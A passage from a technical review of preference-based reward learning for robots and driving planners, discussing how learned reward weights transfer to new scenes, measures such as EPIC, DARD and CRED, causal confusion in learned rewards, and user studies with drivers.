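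A low correlation also doesn't always mean a large loss of reward. In two of the five plotted driving scenes, almost every set of weights gave a near-optimal drive for four of the five users, so there was little difference between estimates to predict. For one user of the mobile robot, however, even estimates with a similarity of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the relative reward in some scenes. The plots use rescaled rewards, so the actual loss may have been smaller.

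The main weakness of the design is that it used random estimates instead of learned weights. Two random sets of weights of this kind typically have a similarity of roughly 0.8, which is probably worse than a decent query rule would achieve after a few dozen answers. This makes the results look too pessimistic. But a system that asks all its questions in one scene corrects only the errors that show up there, and the remaining errors may be the ones that matter in the next scene. Random estimates don't reproduce this pattern, so the true correlations for learned weights could be higher or lower.

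Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing in several scenes, ideally ones chosen to be difficult. They also propose adjusting the weights after learning. Many sets of weights earn the same reward in training, so the system could pick the one among them that does best in the worst test scene.

Some later studies report both kinds of measure. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) gives weight similarity and regret for simulated users with 8, 16 and 32 features. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a study with 101 participants, averages regret over all the weights the robot still considers possible, so an unsure robot doesn't score well just because its best guess happens to be right. Even so, measuring regret only in the training scene would not test transfer.

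### Comparing rewards without running a planner

Another approach is to compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain why with an example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned that A is best and B is worst. The system behaves perfectly while A is available, but if A becomes unavailable, it picks C, the person's least favourite.

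Their measure, EPIC, works with rewards for single steps, R(s, a, s′), where action a takes the system from situation s to situation s′. It has to ignore differences that never affect the best behaviour, such as scale and shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step. Φ can be any function of the situation, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count less. If Φ measures closeness to the destination, shaping adds reward when the car gets closer and subtracts it when the car moves away, so the car can't gain reward overall by driving back and forth.

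EPIC first removes any shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn actions and situations. EPIC then takes a large sample of steps and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that it limits regret, even in environments that nobody has tested:

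regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the rewards. K is large if the sample rarely includes the steps that the best behaviour would take. Larger rewards or poorer coverage raise the limit on regret, so it is consistent with the unlimited regret in the first theorem of Wilde and Alonso-Mora. Even in good conditions, the limit is loose. With K and ‖R‖ equal to 1 and γ at 0.99, a distance of 0.01 guarantees a regret of at most 16, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. Low regret doesn't guarantee a small distance, because in a scene that leaves the car no choice, regret is zero however wrong the reward is.

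In an encouraging transfer test from the same paper, a simulated point had to find its way around a wall to a goal. The researchers then moved the wall, so programs trained in the first maze ran straight into it. A reward learned from simulated comparisons had an EPIC distance of 0.06 to 0.10 from the true one. A program trained on it in the new maze scored −5.0, about as well as a program trained on the true reward, which scored −6.6. Two rewards learned by a form of inverse reinforcement learning had distances of 0.40 or more, and programs trained on them scored −22.7 and −29.0.

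EPIC can miss errors in places its sample doesn't cover. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matches the true one everywhere except at a remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. On a sample of expert behaviour, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, because experts never go near that spot. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour, the distance was 0.397. A program trained on this reward scored about −30.

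EPIC also asks for the reward of impossible steps, such as a robot teleporting across a room, because it draws the two situations independently. A learned reward can give almost any value there. Wulfe and colleagues therefore developed a dynamics-aware version, DARD, that draws the next situation from a model of how the world moves:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

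In DARD, S′ is now a situation that could follow from s, and S″ is one that could follow from s′. In a simulated reaching task, the researchers compared a reward learned from direct ratings with one learned from comparisons. Programs trained on the ratings-based reward scored 82.3, and those trained on the comparison-based reward scored 32.8. On a sample of random behaviour, EPIC put the comparison-based reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the ratings-based one. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the comparison-based reward and 0.050 for the ratings-based one.

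In exchange, DARD needs a model of movement that still holds where the system will be used. That seems reasonable for a car's physics, but less so for other drivers, who behave differently in different cities. DARD also works badly when neighbouring steps have nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards. Many motion planners have both. Both measures assume that rewards add up step by step, so they can't directly handle a feature such as the closest distance to another car during the whole drive.

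The larger obstacle is that EPIC and DARD need the true reward, or a trusted substitute, for comparison. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace it with a person's ranking of trajectories. Their trajectory alignment coefficient checks whether the reward puts each pair in the same order as the person:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y))

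P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward treats as ties, and Y is the number that only the person treats as ties. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the paper's driving example, a safe trip has a reward of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A 90% chance of a safe trip with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would presumably rather stay parked. If a person with that preference agrees with the reward's ranking of the other five pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

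In one study, 11 people who work with reinforcement learning picked rewards that led to good behaviour 41% more often when they saw the coefficient. The study used a small grid game and didn't test transfer. The coefficient also treats every disagreement alike, whether it concerns a slightly late lane change or a crash. Its practical advantage for motion planners is that people can rank recorded or simulated drives from a new scene before any car has used the learned weights there. The ranked trajectories should all start from the same kind of situation, or shaping can change the result.

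### Choosing questions for the place where the weights will be used

If the system knows in advance where it will use the weights, it can take this into account when it chooses its questions. Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally important, and maximum regret looks only at trajectories in the scene where it plans. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues choose the question after which the remaining candidate rewards should agree most in the new setting:

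score(question) = sum over answers q of E[P(q | w) · P(q | w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

Here w and w′ are two independent draws from the current posterior, and f is high if their rewards agree in the new setting. The two probabilities give more influence to pairs of weights that would both have produced the answer. The system needs only one set of posterior samples to score all the questions, rather than a new set for each possible answer.

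The earlier example with weights on progress and comfort shows how this differs from information gain. The three sets of weights, (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), are equally likely again, and β is 5. The car will later have to choose between C and D, where the first two sets favour C and the third favours D. Let f be 1 if two sets favour the same trajectory and 0 if they don't. Before any question, two random draws agree with a probability of 0.56. Suppose the training scene offers two questions:

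| Question | Features (progress, comfort) | Information gain (bits) | Expected agreement about C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| E or F | (0.8, 0.0) or (0.2, 1.0) | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| G or H | (1.0, 0.3) or (0.0, 0.8) | 0.31 | 0.72 |

Information gain picks the first question, which best separates people who mainly want progress from everyone else. But people who mainly want progress and people with balanced weights would both choose C. The second question better identifies the cautious people who would choose D, so the new rule picks it.

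Ellis and colleagues use more detailed measures of agreement. One takes a list of comparisons from the new setting and checks how well each set of weights predicts the answers that the other would favour:

f(w, w′) = g(w, w′) + g(w′, w)

g(w, w′) = sum over these comparisons of log P(answer favoured by w′ | w)

The second measure compares how the two rewards rank a list of trajectories, and the third is the EPIC distance with its sign reversed.

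In the first test, each trajectory is a set of 15 random numbers that serve as its features, with no robot involved. In the training setting, all 15 features follow a bell curve around zero. In the new setting, ten of them are always close to −1 or 1. Over 50 random sets of true weights, the prediction and ranking measures both led to significantly better agreement with the true reward in the new setting than information gain did.

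In the second test, the researchers simulated a robot arm that feeds a patient and has to learn where to hold the spoon. The questions were about movements of a Sawyer arm, but the learned reward was meant for a Jaco arm, which has a different build. The true reward was the spoon's closeness to a hidden position. Over 100 runs, all three measures again did better than information gain.

Simulated users gave all the answers in these tests. They followed the choice model that the system assumed and contradicted their true reward about 5% of the time. The researchers also judged success by the same measures of agreement that the rules maximise, and didn't report the reward of any trajectory planned in the new setting. The results therefore show that the rules increase agreement, but not that they lead to better rides. The Jaco test is also an easy case of transfer, since the right place for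 the spoon doesn't depend on which arm holds it.

For a car, this method would require example trajectories from roundabouts, motorways and other places before the questions begin. Manufacturers could simulate these, and the passenger would still only need to answer questions about simple scenes. The method can't account for kinds of scene that are missing from the examples.

### Varying the training scene

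A system that doesn't know where it will end up can ask about many different scenes. This is the idea behind CRED, which searches over scenes as well as pairs of trajectories:

best question = max over scenes θ of [max over pairs (A, B) possible in θ of information gain]

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) tests whether weights learned this way work on new maps. It is one of the few studies that plan with learned weights in unseen environments and report the reward lost. In the first task, a robot crosses a grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. It learned the weights on one map, or on variations of it, and was tested on three others. In the second task, a delivery robot learned on an artificial network of 12 street segments and then planned routes on a real street map, where some segments were about 80 times as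 long as any in training.

The table shows the average percentage of reward lost on the new maps for 10 simulated users.

| How the system chose comparisons | Grid | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories, one scene | 4.43 | 0.33 |
| Variations on the current best plan, one scene | 6.32 | 0.62 |
| Variations on the current best plan, varied scenes | 4.77 | 3.49 |
| Best plans for different possible weights, one scene | 4.54 | 1.72 |
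| Best plans for different possible weights, varied scenes (CRED) | 0.70 | 0.01 |

CRED had the smallest loss on both tasks, and its lead was statistically significant on the grid. Neither of its two parts helped much alone, and on the street map each did worse than asking about random trajectories in a single scene.

With the other methods, weights learned on one map typically lose the user less than 7% of the reward on another, but the losses vary widely. For random trajectories on the grid, the average loss was 4.4%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points, so most plans must have lost little and a few a great deal. This is consistent with plans changing abruptly. The percentages may also understate the losses for every method, since the street task gives a large reward for reaching the destination, and including it in the total makes any loss look smaller.

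Tung and colleagues assume that the robot knows the right features and that people weigh them the same way everywhere. Under these conditions, the simulations suggest that transfer usually works but occasionally fails badly.

The 2026 version of CRED included a study with 25 people, who each answered six questions per task. Tung and colleagues told them what to prefer, for example that the robot should avoid carrying coffee over electronics, so the true weights were known. They then compared the learned and true rewards over a grid of possible feature values, which covers more than the scenes in the questions. With CRED's questions, the median correlation was 0.97 for the coffee task and 0.78 for choosing a delivery route. With questions that used random trajectories in random scenes, it was 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference in the coffee task was not statistically significant. People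 also found CRED's pairs easier to compare. This matters because the random questions had done well on the delivery task with simulated users, which are not confused by strange pairs.

### New objects and new robots

A new scene can also contain objects that the reward has no weight for. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) give the example of a robot that learns to pack a paintbrush for an art class and later finds modelling clay on the table. Their system learns a linear reward from demonstrations, not comparisons, and never changes it afterwards. A language model, GPT-4o from 2024, infers what the demonstrations had in common, such as packing art supplies, then matches each new object to one from training that serves the same purpose or marks it as irrelevant. Here it matches the clay to the paintbrush, so the planner scores the clay as if it were the paintbrush.

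The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often the reward correctly predicted which of two trajectories a simulated person would prefer. It did 20% better than the next best method when packing a backpack or filling a drawer, and 7% better when carrying a mug or sweeping up a spill. Matching objects by appearance or name led to predictable errors, such as treating a toothbrush as a paintbrush. The reward also favoured the right objects in tests with a real Franka arm. The method depends on the language model choosing the right level of generality, and it has no way to indicate uncertainty.

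In other cases, the object is familiar but its importance changes. For example, a robot can ignore a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. In *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), people teach the robot separately for each feature how its importance changes with context, so that the same weights can apply whether the stove is on or off.

*PrefO2O* (2026) transfers preferences between robots with different bodies in simulated manipulation tasks. It matches their movements after converting them into a learned description that leaves out the robot's build and keeps things like relative motion. Its performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points after a change of body, while the ranking of the competing methods changed completely. Learning from several source tasks generally worked better than learning from one.

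## Experiments with missing or misleading features

The simulated users in the previous section mostly judged trajectories by features that the system also measured. A real system may lack a feature the person cares about, or include an irrelevant one that happens to correlate with what they like. Either way, the system can learn a reward that fails in a new scene, even if the person answers every question correctly.

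Suppose a passenger cares only about the gap to the car in front. The system measures slowness and gap, each from 0 to 1. All its questions to the passenger are about a busy single-lane road, where driving more slowly is the only way to leave a larger gap. The new scene is a motorway with a slow lorry ahead and an empty lane beside it.

| Scene | Trajectory | Slowness | Gap | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0.5, 0.5) | Score with weights (0, 1) |
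|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | Hang back | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Single lane | Keep up | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Motorway | Stay close behind the lorry | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Motorway | Move to the empty lane | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

On the single-lane road the passenger prefers to hang back, and with β = 5 all three sets of weights give that answer a probability of 0.92. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies all three probabilities by the same number, so the posterior stays the same however many times the passenger gives this answer. If the three sets start out equally likely, the average weights stay at (0.5, 0.5). With these weights, the planner stays close behind the lorry on the motorway, and the passenger gets a reward of 0.2 instead of 0.7.

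Testing the weights on new comparisons from the single-lane road wouldn't reveal the problem, because the weights predict those answers correctly too. Choosing questions by information gain wouldn't help either, since every question about that road scores zero. But the posterior stays wide, so a system that tracks it can at least detect its own uncertainty. One answer about the motorway would raise the average weight on the gap to 0.81, and the planner would change lanes.

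A missing feature is harder to detect. Suppose the system measures slowness and smoothness but not the gap, and all the trajectories are equally smooth. Ten answers in favour of hanging back raise the probability that only slowness matters from one third to 85%, so more answers make the system more confident in the wrong reward. If the system then asked about the motorway, the passenger would choose the faster trajectory. No positive weight on slowness fits that choice, so the system would have to treat the choice as a mistake.

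### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in three simulated tasks: a two-joint arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. They took a program that does the task well and made it act at random some of the time. They then compared every pair among 324 of the resulting trajectories, for a total of 52,326 comparisons, and used the task's known true reward to generate the preferences.

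A neural network learned a reward from these answers, using raw inputs such as positions, joint angles and forces. The researchers then trained a new program to maximize the learned reward and compared it with one trained on the true reward. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the program trained on the learned reward.

| Task | Held-out answers predicted correctly | Learned reward collected | True reward collected | Success rate |
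|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward was wrong, even though it predicted over 90% of the answers. The badly behaved programs scored higher on it than the successful ones did, so a weak search can't explain these failures.

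In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a signed distance, which gave a spoon behind the person's head a higher reward than one at the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was very slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the network gave it a small positive weight. By spinning much faster than in training, the arm turned this small error into a large reward. Hard limits on speed and acceleration make it harder for a motion planner to exploit such an error.

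More data helped substantially only in the feeding task, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with the full set. In the other two tasks, success never exceeded 10%.

### Distractors, noise and hidden information

Tien and colleagues then changed the inputs and the preference answers. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, so joint angles and speeds are distractors. Removing them greatly improved the arm's behaviour, and performance worsened almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The true reward does depend on that position, but in a different form.

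Noisy answers also made the learned rewards worse. In one test, a simulated user who followed the logistic choice model contradicted the true reward in fewer than 3% of comparisons. Performance still dropped sharply, even though accuracy on held-out answers stayed high. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% accuracy that had been trained on less data.

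The EPIC distance from the true reward again depended on which situations the researchers sampled. In situations from the training data, the feeding reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165). In situations that the trained programs reached, it was farther from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130).

Hiding relevant information hurt performance even more. When the reward network had no information about the food, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. (The 97.3% is higher than the rate in the table, probably because this test used a larger network.) A program trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food. The robot could therefore do the task without this information, but the reward network needed it to learn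 what to reward.

The learned reward for scratching failed even when the network had all the relevant inputs, perfect answers and no distractors. A scratch requires contact near the itch, movement since the last contact, and limited force, and the network never learned to combine them. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added an input that records whether the robot has just scratched. In a running task, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly, and the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward. Both results support giving the system features that already express what people care about.

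Two remedies failed. The researchers tried penalising the program for moving into situations unlike the training data, but it exploited the penalty and performed even worse. They also tried 50 rounds of new comparisons that included the program's latest behaviour, but performance stayed poor even though prediction errors stayed low. This second test was preliminary and did not use a query rule to select informative pairs.

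These networks were far more flexible than a weighted sum of a dozen driving features, and the programs trained on them could reach very unusual situations. A driving planner's failures would probably be less extreme. But it also searches for the trajectory with the highest learned score, so it tends to find trajectories whose scores are too high.

### Training new programs on a finished reward

Many studies judge a learned reward by the behaviour of the program that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that this can hide a bad reward. The program may behave well because it received useful feedback at each stage of training, even if the final reward couldn't teach the same behaviour to a new program. They therefore froze the final reward and trained new programs on it from scratch.

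The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In each run, the system learned from 2,000 comparisons of short clips while the original program trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps. The researchers did ten runs for each amount of training and trained five new programs per run. Training the original program for longer improved it but made the new programs worse.

They suggest that a well-trained program produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little information about the clumsy movement a new program starts with. With less training, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. A car that learns only from comparisons of its own decent rides could have the same problem if a software update gives it a new planner that considers different manoeuvres.

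McKinney and colleagues also tested a reward ensemble, which averages several networks trained on different samples of the answers. In a simulated two-room building, the robot earns reward for staying in one room, so the comparisons contain little information about the other. Single networks sometimes gave very high rewards to places in the unfamiliar room, and many new programs went there. Averaging five networks made these spurious rewards smaller, and every new program did at least as well as the original. The ensemble hardly changed the original program's performance, so the usual evaluation would not have shown its benefit.

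These were simple environments with simulated answers. In another small grid world, more training didn't cause the same failure. But the test is easy to apply to motion planning. Researchers can keep the weights, replace the planner, and check whether people still like the drives.

### Misleading cues in recorded data

A system that learns offline can choose which recordings to compare from a fixed set, but it can't create a new trajectory to separate two features. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid-world tasks with planted misleading cues. In three, the robot carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the robot goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success well, but the water would also be calm if the robot stopped anywhere else.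 In the other three tasks, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90% of training scenes, but not in the test.

The proposed remedy, IMPEC, builds a ranked list of trajectories. It picks a new trajectory whose place in the list should give the most information about the reward, then finds that place by asking a person to compare it with trajectories already in the list. Inserting a trajectory into a list of 15 takes about four comparisons if each one halves the remaining range. The system can then infer how the new trajectory compares with all 15. This inference assumes that preferences are consistent, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

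| Average true reward over five runs | Random comparisons | Volume removal | Information gain | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water glass, empty room | 12.90 | 14.66 | 7.33 | 18.13 |
| Water glass, moving obstacles | 7.17 | 4.06 | 5.34 | 11.78 |
| Water glass, lava | 8.70 | 9.75 | 13.33 | 17.65 |
| Lava, usual goal position | 3.51 | 4.66 | 3.60 | 7.21 |
| Fetch a key, usual colour | 10.60 | 10.80 | 9.93 | 11.52 |
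| Go to a door, usual position | 1.58 | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

IMPEC had the best average in five of the six tasks. Ordinary information gain did worse than the baseline in four, so choosing informative pairs doesn't reliably protect against misleading cues. Most of the difference between methods came from how often each one learned the planted cue instead of the goal. Each method had only five runs, so the evidence for IMPEC's lead is modest.

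The method may also be sensitive to noise, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. One wrong answer can misplace a trajectory in the ranking and produce many false comparisons. Ranking also can't separate two features that coincide in every recording. The cues in these tasks were strong but imperfect, so some trajectories could reveal the difference.

### Adding a learned feature to hand-written ones

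For driving, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, kept the hand-written features and added one learned by a neural network:

reward at each moment = w · (hand-written features) + v · (learned feature)

The four hand-written features measure how well the car stays in its lane, keeps its speed, heads along the road and avoids the other car. The network computes the fifth feature from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car, so it can combine these measurements in ways the hand-written formulas don't allow.

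Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons in a simulator. For each comparison, the system picked two sets of weights that were both plausible but far apart, and showed the best trajectory for each set. The researchers didn't use information gain to choose the comparisons because it could produce pairs such as a car that repeatedly hits another and a car that leaves the road and reverses.

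Training started from a random network and the weights learned for the hand-written features during the questions. It updated the network on every pass through the first 70 answers but updated the weights only every 20 passes. The researchers repeated this 40 times for each person and kept the five networks that best predicted the other 30 answers. They then tested those five on 75 further comparisons, the same for everyone.

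The learned feature improved the share of correct predictions by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 people. The exception was the person whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. The best trajectories were nearly identical for almost everyone with hand-written features alone, but varied from person to person once the learned feature was added. They all stayed on the road and avoided collisions, except for the person whose predictions hadn't improved.

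The study did not test the learned feature in new scenes. The other car made the same lane change in every comparison, so the 75 test questions showed new pairs of trajectories in a familiar situation. A network can learn preferences that make sense only in that situation. One person's learned feature, for example, was highest just to the left of the other car. Katz and colleagues interpreted this as a wish to keep up with traffic, but in another scene that spot might be a verge or an oncoming lane.

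That feature also gave the same value in front of the other car as behind it, because the network received only the distance between the cars. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the feature favoured being in front. For some other people, the same input had a different effect. A learned feature can therefore make up for a badly chosen formula, but not for a measurement the network never receives.

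### Few features or flexible rewards

Weights for a handful of hand-written features can be learned from few answers, and using so few features limits what the system can get wrong, but they can't represent a preference that nobody anticipated. A neural network can represent such a preference but needs far more data. The small network used by Katz and colleagues has, by a rough count, 600 adjustable numbers, and it learned from 70 answers, each giving at most one bit of information. They suggest that a reward made only of learned features might also work well, but might need too much data. Over 50,000 comparisons weren't enough for the scratching task, so hand-written features with one learned addition seem a better choice for a system that learns from a single passenger.

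Another advantage of hand-written features is that engineers can inspect their weights. Inspection can miss problems, though, because weights like the (0.5, 0.5) in the motorway example look sensible. Engineers can learn more by inventing a trajectory that separates the features, such as a slow car very close to a lorry, and checking its score.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used invented inputs to examine neural networks. One network was trained to reward a robot for reaching a goal block in a grid. The robot covers the block when it arrives, and maps of the pixels that affected the network's output suggested that it gave the reward whenever no goal block was visible. When the researchers removed the block, the network gave the full reward. It had learned this rule from exact reward values, which are much more informative than comparisons.

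In a changed version of the grid with two goal blocks, the network's outputs were wrong, but programs trained on them still did almost as well as programs trained on the true reward. The programs trained on the network's outputs would have failed if the grid had contained an object that removes all the blocks. Good behaviour in one new scene is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

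### Asking for reasons as well as preferences

Since 2025, several researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity by asking people for more than a choice. Earlier systems asked people to pick the deciding feature from a list. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with reasons in ordinary language, such as "because it avoids collisions".

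Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each reason into a direction in the space that represents trajectories. It then splits each trajectory's representation φ into a part along the reason's direction ψ and a remainder:

part explained by the reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

remainder = φ − part explained by the reason

Training makes the first part explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also makes the remainders of the two trajectories contribute equally to the reward, so they can't explain the choice.

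A simplified version with two features, slowness and gap, shows how this would help in the motorway example. Hanging back beats keeping up by 0.5 on both. If the passenger says "because it leaves a bigger gap", the reason covers only the gap feature. The remaining difference of 0.5 in slowness must then contribute nothing, so slowness must have a weight of zero. The system learns the weights (0, 1), and the planner moves to the empty lane. But it would learn the same weights from someone who also likes driving slowly and didn't mention it. The looser version allows for this by only requiring the stated reason to matter more than the rest.

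In simulation, Hwang and colleagues trained rewards for robot arms that should handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward predicted the right preference in the picking task:

| Training | From positions and other measurements | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 17% |
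| Two tasks, no reasons | 60% | 17% |
| Two tasks, with reasons (stricter version) | 82% | 71% |

Accuracy from measurements was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. With camera images and four training tasks, accuracy was 96% with reasons and 53% without them. In a separate test on a new task, pick-and-place without a wall, reasons raised accuracy from 55% to 66%, which is still far from reliable. The reasons were artificial, and in the cube tasks they were always correct. Real passengers may give vague reasons or invent them afterwards.

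In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used answers from real people in a car-racing game with an MPC planner. A person drove in a learned simulator to produce clips, then labelled each clip in a pair as safe or unsafe and gave a preference only if both were safe. If only one clip was safe, the system trained the reward to prefer it with a probability of 1. If both were safe, the target for the preferred clip was 0.75. Under the logistic choice model, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1, while a target of 1 keeps increasing the difference, so safety counts for more than speed.

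With 500 comparisons, the safety questions increased the average answering time from 7.36 to 7.88 seconds. Over ten test drives, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with preferences alone, but it scored fewer points because it slowed down for bends. When the researchers corrupted answers about unsafe clips, the method still worked to some extent with 10% of them wrong but failed beyond 15%.

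These justifications indicate how much an answer matters, but not which visual cue made a clip unsafe. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but performance dropped significantly when they changed both. Kazantzidis and colleagues suspect that the learned reward associated grey with road and green with grass. The planner's learned simulator hadn't been trained on the new colours either, so the reward may not be the only cause of the drop.

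The system can also report its uncertainties to the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations in which a robot arm carries coffee past a laptop at varying distances. The distances may vary because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or because they were too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to it. In the paper's model, each feature's influence on a demonstration is the product of its weight and the person's attention to it, so the data look the same if either is zero.

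Their system measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which a robot either pursues or ignores that feature. If the variation suggests that the person neglected a feature, the system names it and prompts for new demonstrations that take it into account. The later method of Merker and colleagues prompts for comparisons instead. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so they can detect that someone paid too little attention to a listed feature but can't discover unlisted ones.

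## Studies with drivers in simulators and test cars

Learning weights from someone's own driving assumes that they want to be driven the way they drive. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) describes a 2017 experiment that tested this assumption. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. They returned at a later date as passengers, and in four traffic tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car, each experienced four driving styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's.

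The passengers did not know that one of the four driving styles was their own. The researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own drives from quirks of the simulator. The passengers rated how much they would want each style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own driving. The researchers compared the styles using a defensiveness score, which averaged features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

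Overall, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of people preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify the style that actually was closest. The defensiveness of the style they thought was their own correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

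Basu concludes that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But they may instead have assumed that a driving style was their own because they enjoyed the ride. Either way, recordings of a person's driving give a biased estimate of how they want a car to drive.

Adding a fixed amount of caution to the recorded style wouldn't correct this bias. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks. In the task with the slowing car, several people had left more room than the "defensive" car did, and on average they preferred a less defensive ride than their own. While watching their own drive, one of them complained that the car left more room than they would have. The simulator didn't move, so the passengers couldn't feel the braking or cornering that might bother them in a real car.

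### Asking which feature decided the choice

Comparisons avoid this problem because people judge rides without producing them. Sadigh and colleagues followed their simulations of volume removal with a user study of driving preferences. According to Basu, its participants had fairly similar preferences: they put a high weight on speed and strongly disliked getting close to other cars. This similarity makes personal weights hard to test, because weights fitted to an average person would also suit most individuals. A convincing test would compare each person's weights with someone else's.

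Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question to each comparison: which feature was most responsible for your choice? Their model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(person names feature f) = exp(β_f · |w_f · d_f|) / sum over all features i of exp(β_f · |w_i · d_i|)

Here d_f is the difference in feature f between the two trajectories, and β_f sets how reliably people pick the right feature. (The paper first prints the formula with the weight outside the absolute value, which would make people least likely to name a feature they strongly dislike.) The system multiplies the probability of the feature answer by the probability of the comparison answer and updates the posterior as usual.

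The extra answer can resolve an ambiguity that comparisons alone can't. In the earlier single-lane example, hanging back beat keeping up by 0.5 on both slowness and gap, so the passenger's choice didn't show which of the two mattered. Suppose β_f is 5 and the passenger also says that the gap decided the choice. The probability of this answer is 0.08 for someone who cares only about slowness, 0.50 for someone who cares equally about both, and 0.92 for someone who cares only about the gap. If these three kinds of passenger were equally likely beforehand, the answer raises the average weight on the gap from 0.50 to 0.78, which is enough for the planner to move to the empty lane on the motorway. The question can help only if the gap is on the list of features.

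In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated a rationality parameter, β, which measures how consistently people answered the comparisons. It was 1.6 when people answered only comparisons and 5.65 when they also named a feature. If two trajectories differed in reward by 0.5, people would pick the better one 69% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second. Naming a feature may have made people think harder, but the system also chose different pairs when it asked about features. It favoured trajectories that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to compare.

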